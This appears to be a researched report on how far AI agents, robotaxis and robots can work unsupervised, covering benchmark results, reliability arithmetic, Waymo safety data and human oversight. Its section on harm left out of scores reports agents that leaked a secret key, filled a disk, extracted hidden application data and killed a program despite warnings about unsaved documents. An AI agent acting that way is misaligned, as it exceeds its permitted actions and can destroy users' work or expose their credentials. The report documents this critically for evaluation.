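The same Claude model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the 2024 OSWorld test. The difference comes mostly from the tasks. The median task in the older test takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. In the original study, as Zhu and Cai report, humans completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best AI system completed less than 12.2%. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 had passed the human figure with 75%, according to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*. The article also relays criticism from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks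 AI progress, that about 15% of the tasks can be solved from a command line without using the graphical interface, another 30% allow shortcuts through Python scripts, and 10% depend on web data that changes.

Full completion is a better measure than partial credit for unattended work, because if an agent completes only half of a visa application, someone has to find out what is missing. Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev, a website that tracks agent benchmarks, ranks systems by partial credit because that separates them more clearly. Full completion can be harsh, since missing one checkpoint out of 27 counts as a failure, however trivial the checkpoint. Partial credit is more informative when a person will finish the job anyway.

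Giving the agents more steps did not solve the problem. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Success rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any longer ones.

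### What goes wrong over an hour or two

Agents were weakest when they had to work out facts that nobody had stated, keep track of many items, or notice that an earlier fact no longer held. Their failures had little to do with pressing the right button.

Visual work still requires precision. When agents rebuilt a support bracket from its drawing, they read the dimensions and produced a plausible part, but the geometry was wrong. A person who glanced at the result might have accepted it. Agents also lost the timing of the cuts when editing video, because they worked from a few still frames.

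Keeping track of a long job is a different skill. An agent's record of its own work grows with every step, and the harness or the model eventually has to compress it, which can remove exact figures and conditions. On the expense claim, Opus 4.7 retained much of the evidence across a long series of screens but still got the daily allowance and attachments wrong. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem: agents find it harder to retrieve relevant facts as the record gets longer, even when nothing has been deleted.

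One purchasing task tested whether agents notice new information. While the agent was reading a request, a chat message arrived that overrode an earlier rule, and a later correction changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to disregard the messages. Opus 4.7 clicked accurately and kept the spreadsheet in order, but it missed a colleague's approval of a purchase and so was working from outdated information.

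Asking is harder to evaluate, because a cautious agent could ask about everything. In a task about a student visa form, the agent needed proof of funds that was not in the files. Weaker agents submitted the form without it instead of asking the simulated user. On the six tasks that tested this ability, Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% partial credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%, but six tasks are too few to rank the two models. The simulated user always answers, but an employee may be asleep, so an unattended agent also needs to know what it can safely do while it waits.

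The agents did little to check or repair their own work. Verification took up about 10% of their activity, and recovering from and fixing mistakes took less than 7% for every model. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and carried on with its plan anyway. These proportions come from one run per model on each task, so they are better evidence of what the agents did than of why. But the agents failed most of their tasks, which suggests that they spent little time on repairs because they missed errors, not because they made few.

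Ma and colleagues tried to fix several of these weaknesses by dividing the work among three copies of a model. A manager keeps a written list of what the task requires and what has been done, but has no access to the computer. An executor does one piece of the job at a time, starting each with a fresh memory. An auditor then inspects the files and screens, but cannot change them or see the executor's reasoning. The manager marks an item complete only when the auditor has found evidence that it is done.

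The arrangement raised the pass rate of the model Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work. On *OSWorld 2.0* the same model improved from 2.8% to 8.3%, though the new set-up also changed how it could operate the computer. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of 34 tasks, a difference of about five tasks. The gains show that some failures came from poor record-keeping and self-assessment, which developers can improve without a better model. Even with these gains, Opus left about two thirds of that subset unfinished.

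### Harm that the score leaves out

An agent can meet every requirement of a task and still do damage. The researchers therefore wrote separate safety checks for some of the tasks and kept the results out of the completion score. In one case, an agent uploaded a software project as instructed but also published a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing job. The disk filled up, which could have crashed the system.

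The researchers also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to see what the agents did when they got stuck. In about a third of the tasks, an agent bypassed the interface a user would see. In about 14%, an agent extracted data that an application keeps hidden. When an office program showed an unexpected prompt, one agent repeatedly killed the program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

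A third is a high figure, but it counts shortcuts whether or not they caused harm. Reading a web page's data directly may be harmless and quicker than scrolling. Killing a program with unsaved documents can lose someone's work, and a careful assistant would have asked first. The researchers found that the agents tended to force their way past obstacles, which is worrying for unattended use because nobody is there to see which kind of shortcut an agent takes.

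### Later scores, and which of them are comparable

Scores have risen considerably since June, but developers have not all run the same test. The benchmark's maintainers changed some tasks and their grading in August. OpenAI and Google report results for a subset of tasks that do not need the internet, and Anthropic modified some tasks and grading for its own run, as Steel.dev notes. The AI software company Vellum has reproduced Anthropic's figures for both measures. The table gives selected results up to late November 2026.

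| Model | Who ran the test | Conditions | Fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | June tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 500 steps | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 500 steps | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August tasks, Meta's harness | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | August tasks | 36.1% | 72.9% |
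| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | August tasks | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August tasks, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August tasks, offline subset | Not given | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August tasks, offline subset, best of three runs | Not given | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 5's scores on *OSWorld 2.0* show how much the conditions matter. Snorkel AI, a research partner of the benchmark, recorded 31.4% full completion, and Anthropic reported 39.6%. The public leaderboard, which Snorkel AI hosts, lists a third figure, 44.3%, for the same model at the same effort setting and does not explain the difference. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is larger than the gap between most of the models in the table.

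Comparisons are safest between runs by the same organisation under the same conditions. For example, in simulations of working speed on the offline subset, OpenAI reports 72.6% partial credit for the newer GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes.

Another version, OSWorld 2.1, is already in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists partial scores from 79.5% to 89.3% for several recent models on OSWorld 2.1's offline tasks. In the earlier results, full completion rose by slightly less than one point for each point of partial credit. If that relationship held here, an agent scoring 89.3% would have finished about half of the tasks, though this is only a rough guess because the tasks differ. The highest full-completion figure on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in late November was 44.3%, so even the best published run left more than half of the tasks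 incomplete.

### Mistakes in the marking

Benchmarks also mark some correct work as wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every run from its screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of the others. In 15.3% of the 150 runs, the agent had either done the task correctly or been given an impossible one.

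The error rate for the 57 runs from OSWorld was 17.5%. Most of these errors came from checking programs that did not recognise valid alternative solutions. One task asked the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

These marking errors matter most near the top of the scale. In June 2026 four of Anthropic's models scored between 83.4% and 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, according to figures compiled by R&D World (2026). If 17.5% of the remaining failures were marking errors, a score of 85% should be about 87.6%, a correction larger than the differences between the four models. The true share of failures caused by marking errors may be higher for strong models, since they solve the fair tasks and are left with the broken ones.

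But the corrected figure could also be too high. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they cannot tell how often a checker accepts bad work. A related test suggests this may happen. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used AI judges to score more than 2,800 intermediate goals across over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld. The gap may mean that an agent sometimes reaches the right final state without doing all the steps properly, although the tests' different graders could account for some of it.

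For unattended work, wrongly accepting a result is a more serious error than wrongly rejecting one. A false failure wastes some of an employer's time, but a false pass may lead the employer to give an agent a job it cannot do.

Among the 122 runs that really failed, errors in planning and in checking results were more common than misplaced clicks or faulty commands. This agrees with the findings from the longer tasks, even though many of these jobs were far shorter.

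### The arithmetic of long tasks

The formula for a run of successes also gives a simple model of why an agent can look reliable on short jobs and fail on long ones. If a task has $n$ independent steps, each with probability $p$ of success, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = P^{1/n}$$

Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task in the June tests when it could send only one command at a time. To finish half of its 318-step tasks, an agent needs to get each step right about 99.78% of the time, which is one mistake in every 460 steps. To finish 95% of them, it needs about 99.984%, or one mistake in every 6,200 steps.

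| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 30 steps | Chance of finishing 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.78% | 94% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |
| 99.984% | 99.5% | 95% |

A small improvement in reliability can produce a sudden jump in the length of work that an agent can handle. The difference between 99% and 99.9% reliability per step looks modest on a 30-step task, but on a 318-step task an agent with 99% reliability almost never finishes, while one with 99.9% usually does.

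A model that assumes a fixed risk of failure per step is useful for intuition but predicts real results badly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on tasks of about 30 steps, which would imply a reliability of 99.4% per step. In the longer test it averaged about 190 steps without batching, which should give it a 32% chance of finishing. With batching it made about 482 tool calls, which should give it less than 6%. It completed 18.5% of tasks without batching and 20.6% with it. Batching more than doubled the number of calls, yet the agent did slightly better, so the risk per tool call is evidently not fixed.

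One reason is that some steps matter more than others. Waiting made up about 14% of the agents' actions in the longer tasks, and an agent can hardly get waiting wrong. But if an agent misreads a rule about which purchases are allowed, everything that follows can be wrong, even if it carries out each later step perfectly.

Recovery also changes the result. If an agent notices and fixes a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do any harm, its chance of finishing becomes

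$$P = \bigl[1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr]^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 4% chance of completing a 318-step task if it can't fix its mistakes. If it fixes 78% of them, the chance rises to 50%. To reach 95%, it would have to fix about 98.4%. Developers can improve an agent either by preventing errors or by helping it catch them, and catching them may be easier when the agent already makes few. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

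Errors are also connected. An early mistake can distort later decisions, which makes long tasks harder than the formula suggests, but connected errors can also make repeated success more likely. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The model probably answers some kinds of question reliably and fails others reliably, rather than having an independent 91% chance of success on every attempt, which would give the same result. To know what to delegate, a user would need to know which kinds are which, not just the average.

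### Time horizons

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and research, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that shows how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours, measured in human working time.

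Ma and colleagues summarise the trend in AI systems' time horizons as a doubling roughly every seven months, accelerating to about every four months for recent models. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

Most unattended work needs a higher success rate, which shortens the horizon. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of work, an agent with a 50% horizon of $h_{50}$ would have a horizon at success rate $q$ of

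$$h_q = h_{50} \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

By this formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. A 12-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to just under four hours at 80%, about 53 minutes at 95%, and about ten minutes at 99%. The actual gap depends on why the agent fails. If it sometimes fails short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, as computer-use agents do, the horizons at high success rates are even shorter.

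The best models have become difficult to measure this way. The curve is reliable only if the test includes plenty of tasks on which an agent fails about half the time. For a model with a horizon of several days, METR would need many tasks that take a skilled person several days, and people to do them. In May 2026 METR described estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Strong models are also difficult to measure with OSWorld-Verified, because they now pass most of its short tasks and marking errors make results on the rest less clear.

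The benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because somebody has already specified them clearly, gathered what they need and written a way to check the answers. Zhu and Cai point out that a long horizon is evidence of ability, but an employer can't infer from it how long an agent can safely work alone.

Horizons measured on software work do not reliably apply to office desktop work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed at most 24% of the desktop tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Either their 50% horizon on desktop work was much shorter than 45 minutes, or the test contained too few easy tasks to find it. XLANG Lab's researchers compared tasks directly and found that agents generally did worse on tasks that took people longer. But of the tasks that took a person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Many of the hard ones required quick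 reactions or sharp visual perception, which people use almost without noticing.

### How far the trends reach

Forecasts based on time horizons depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. If the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a 40-hour working week in about September 2026 and a working month in about May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches a working week in about February 2027 and a working month in about the spring of 2028, a year later than at the faster pace.

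XLANG Lab's researchers think that desktop work will follow the same curve only partly, and that agents need better memory, quicker reactions and more self-correction. They expected progress to depend more on these than on larger models or longer runs. Results since June partly support this view. Ma and colleagues improved existing models through better record-keeping and checking alone. But newer models have also done much better under the same limit of 500 steps, so better models evidently matter a lot too.

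The researchers also expected further gains to become steeply more expensive, because the best agent in June used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 to score less than eight percentage points higher. Cost has been less of an obstacle than it seemed. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports that its agent Sai completes 28.25% of the tasks at $15.70 each, according to Steel.dev. Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 20.6% at about $72 each. Simular ran the test itself, so the result needs independent confirmation.

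People still clearly outperform AI agents on long tasks across different devices. OS-Omni, a benchmark that appeared on 27 November 2026, covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Its creators found significant gaps between agents and people, as Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*.

The success rate an employer needs may matter more than any of this. Under the constant-risk formula, moving from 50% to 99% success on tasks of the same length takes about six more doublings. That adds two years at the faster pace and about three and a half at the slower one. Agents that succeed half the time on a week's work in late 2026 or early 2027 would reach 99% in late 2028 or late 2030. Better recovery from errors could bring those dates forward, and a slowdown in the trend would push them back.

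## Driverless cars and robots

Driving is the clearest example of how a system that uses cameras and other sensors can go from assisting a person to operating without one. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In February 2026, its roughly 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Police have recorded crashes by human drivers for decades, so researchers can compare the cars' safety with that of people.

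### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 based on who drives, who watches the road, and who has to act when the system can't handle a situation.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Acting when the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | System does one, person the other | Person | Person |
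| 2 | System | Person | Person, immediately |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in certain conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, in all conditions | System | System |

These numbers don't match the five levels for software agents, which describe the user's role. Waymo's cars are at level 4 and work only within an "operational design domain", the set of roads, speeds and weather for which their developers built them. No level 5 car exists yet, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

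The middle levels are difficult because they depend on a person who has little to do. At level 2 the driver must stay alert while the car drives, but IIHS warns that the monotony wears down attention and that many drivers trust the system too much. At level 3 the driver may stop watching but has to take over on request. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 950 feet in ten seconds, and in that time the driver has to look up, understand the traffic and decide what to do. Google ran into this problem in 2013, when employees testing its cars napped, put on make-up and used their phones on the freeway. It gave up on handing control back to the driver and set out to build cars that didn't need one.

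### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. To prevent false alarms, Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking and switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car.

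Vasquez had a television show streaming on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing little about the complacency that automation encourages. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had made Vasquez alone responsible for catching rare errors, in conditions that made catching them unlikely.

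### Removing the safety driver

California lets companies remove the safety driver in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. A separate commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It also kept running supervised cars. Of the 89 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) judged serious enough to report to the police, 25 involved supervised cars.

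Federal regulators have less say before a car is deployed, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting safety standards. In September 2026 Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. According to The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation within hours into how Tesla had concluded that the car met rules that normally require manual controls. Some of the other Teslas in the service still carry safety monitors.

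Once the cars are on the road, regulators rely heavily on incident reports. California has required them from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and NHTSA has required them since 2021. Companies have to report crashes but not how many miles they drive, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for a company that volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does. Companies also fill in the forms differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered "remote". A search of the 2021–2024 reports for "none" would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

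Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, gave an incomplete account of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The software mistook this for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a standard way for a driverless car to make itself safe, but it is only the right choice if the software has correctly identified what just happened.

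Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

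### Help from a distance

People still help run driverless cars. When a Waymo car encounters a situation it can't interpret, it can send a question to a remote assistant. Waymo says these assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously, and the driving software can reject their advice. Only a US-based response team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

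About 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Together they work about 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars provide over 400,000 rides. The average ride can therefore use at most about 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time, even if the assistants are never idle.

How often driverless cars request help from remote staff is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo, Tesla and five other companies all refused to disclose it. The frequency affects whether the cars are fully autonomous. A car that occasionally requests help with a blocked lane still works unattended, like an office agent that stops to request a missing fact, but one that needed a person's approval at every awkward junction would not be working unattended.

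Remote staff do different jobs at different companies. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, while most of the other companies said theirs only advise. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to about 300 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard has set a limit for advice. Delay is therefore most concerning when a person controls the car directly.

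Remote assistants can introduce errors as well as prevent them, however fast the connection. The companies all told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It counts crashes involving its cars, whoever was at fault, and compares them with police records for the same areas. It weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By this measure, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer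 crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

Waymo paid for and carried out this analysis itself, though peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and outsiders can download the data. IIHS made its own comparison, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not crashes, then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

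IIHS found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's figure. This agreement is good evidence that the reduction is real, because the two studies covered different periods and selected crashes in different ways. The studies are not fully independent, however, since both use Waymo's own mileage data and crash reports.

Several criticisms concern the human crash figures used for comparison. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It does cite an insurance study, over 25 million miles, in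 which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years, so newer vehicles alone do not explain the gap.

Another problem, raised by Jang, is that an empty driverless car has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the driverless crashes in the federal data involved an empty car. Someone was injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars carrying passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. Empty cars make driverless crashes look less severe, but they can't explain why there are fewer crashes. As Waymo points out, airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

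Operators' descriptions can mislead too. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these written descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact data to determine which vehicle hit the other. In rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, automated cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle.

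### How much evidence rare harms demand

Even hundreds of millions of miles may not be enough to measure the rarest harms. Suppose that each trial has the same small probability $p$ of failure and that trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

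$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This is the reasoning behind the rule of three failures in $n$ used earlier for payments.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to deaths on US roads. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance a fleet must cover without a death is

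$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The human rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the distance would be about 224 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall within this range, but the calculation applies only to a record with no deaths. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which differ from the city streets where Waymo has driven most. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

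A safe fleet could easily fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and would have only a 22% chance of having none. Serious injuries are more common, so they are easier to measure. Waymo's figures imply about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The true long-run average could plausibly be as high as nearly nine, with the count of three due to chance, but even that average would be about 85% below the human figure.

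An office agent needs a similarly long record to show that it makes a serious error in at most one task in 10,000. It has to complete about 30,000 tasks without a serious error, which would take 600 days at 50 expense claims a day. Someone would also have to check each claim closely enough to find errors in forms that look correct.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet running the same software. Three Waymo cars recently drove into the same closed construction zone, and it makes little sense to count these as three independent failures. New software also makes past miles a weaker guide to future performance. Waymo combines miles from many software releases because splitting them would leave too few miles from each release for a reliable comparison.

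### Dangers that crash rates miss

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from all freeways in the state after an incident in a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, although nobody was hurt there. The DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. It also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

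Waymo had offered freeway rides in California for only a year. It paused them in May 2026 because of similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 cars in June to fix the software, and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). After the ban, it also suspended freeway rides in its other US markets.

The ban is consistent with the safety figures, which cover only surface streets and count only collisions. A car that drives past workers without touching anyone doesn't appear in them. Raw crash counts, on the other hand, can overstate the danger. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

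Waymo's fix for cars that pass stopped school buses may also have failed. The company recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed buses with flashing red lights. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA has since found that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Software updates reach a whole fleet quickly, but an inadequate update leaves the fault in every car.

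### From a camera image to a robot's movement

A driverless taxi only has to drive, whereas developers of general-purpose robots want a machine that can follow an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" in a kitchen it has never seen. Many now use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, many made by people steering the robots by hand or remote control, so that it learns which movement tends to follow from a given scene and instruction.

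RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, controls a robot arm by producing a short string of numbers. They specify how far the arm should move in three directions, how far it should turn around three axes, how far the gripper should open, and whether the task is over. The model divides the range of each part of the movement into 256 steps. Software converts the numbers into motor commands. The arm moves slightly, the camera takes another picture, and the model produces the next string, a few times a second.

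That is too slow for folding a shirt smoothly or catching a slipping glass. Later models, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, generate short bursts of continuous movement at up to 50 commands a second. These bursts have the same drawback as a computer-use agent's batches of clicks: if a glass slips halfway through, the robot may carry on as if still holding it until the model processes a new camera image.

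### How long robots work alone

Public evidence about robots is much weaker than the evidence about driverless taxis. Zhu and Cai, whose review covers work up to August 2026, conclude that experiments have shown robots can do limited tasks, but not that they work reliably without supervision in open settings. Even good laboratory experiments reveal little about rare hazards or repeated unattended use. Sensors can be wrong, motors can be imprecise, parts can wear out, and researchers can't always undo a mistake.

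Companies have reported longer runs. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot using its π*0.6 model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and that another had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These are the company's own tests, and they are short by the standards of the earlier calculation. If a robot works $T$ hours without help, the highest rate of calls for help consistent with that record is about $3/T$ an hour. After two hours without help, the robot might still need it as often as 1.5 times an hour. Thirteen hours without help would lower that limit to about once every four hours, which might be tolerable in one café, but a company with 1,000 such robots would have to be ready for about 230 calls an hour.

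Some products include remote operation from the start. When the company 1X began taking orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it said its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. This is much closer to driving than the advice Waymo's assistants give is. It also means a stranger may see inside the customer's home through the robot's cameras.

Zhu and Cai warn against treating an occasional human intervention as proof that a robot lacks autonomy, or a takeover button as proof that people have effective control. A buyer would learn more from how many hours the robot worked, how often people intervened, and how much human time each intervention took.

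Connecting a model to a machine is getting easier. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a proposed standard that would let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable devices through a common software layer. Under such a standard, an agent built for office work could gain access to laboratory equipment long before anyone had tested the agent with that equipment.

### How far the comparison with software agents goes

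The remaining errors of driverless cars and office agents are often failures to understand the situation. Waymo's cars can steer around traffic but have misread closed lanes and school buses, and office agents click accurately but miss a message that changes the task.

Evidence from driverless cars applies less well to AI agents where it depends on a limited domain. The DMV could ban Waymo's cars from freeways and still let them run on other streets. An agent with a browser and a password has no comparable map of where it may operate, and the websites it uses can be redesigned at any time. An employer can set similar limits by restricting the agent to a few known suppliers, forms and accounts, but the agent would then be less flexible and so less useful.

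Office work also lacks a good human baseline. IIHS was able to compare Waymo with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places, but most employers don't know how often their staff file incorrect expense claims, so they can't tell whether an agent with a 2% error rate is an improvement. They could find out by checking a sample of past claims before delegating the work.

Stopping is the other major difference. A driverless car that loses its connection can usually pull over and wait, although the Cruise crash shows that even this can cause harm. An office agent that stops partway through a task may have deleted the old records without saving the new ones, or paid only one of two linked invoices. Robots can have a similar problem, since an arm carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely let go or switch off. Developers therefore have to work out a safe stopping point for each kind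 of task, and the agent has to recognise when it has reached one.

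## Whether a person can supervise a working agent

A person supervising an agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and correct it in time. The safety driver in Tempe noticed too late. People who oversee office agents usually have more time to react, but they are looking for mistakes in work that appears finished. In two experiments from 2026, participants missed 46% and 61% of such mistakes, and many participants were confident in the work they had accepted.

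### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the part left to people harder, which she called an irony of automation. Designers automate the routine work and ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People keep their skills by using them and know the state of a process by running it, so a supervisor who only watches loses practice and has a poor picture of the situation when they need to step in. As the machine improves and fails less often, the supervisor is even less prepared for each failure.

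Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents in their 2026 paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. For example, an employee who has let an agent file every expense claim for a year may forget which account code covers conference travel, and so miss it when the agent picks the wrong one. The agent also produces plans, explanations and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so even someone who still knows the job finds it hard to follow what the agent is doing.

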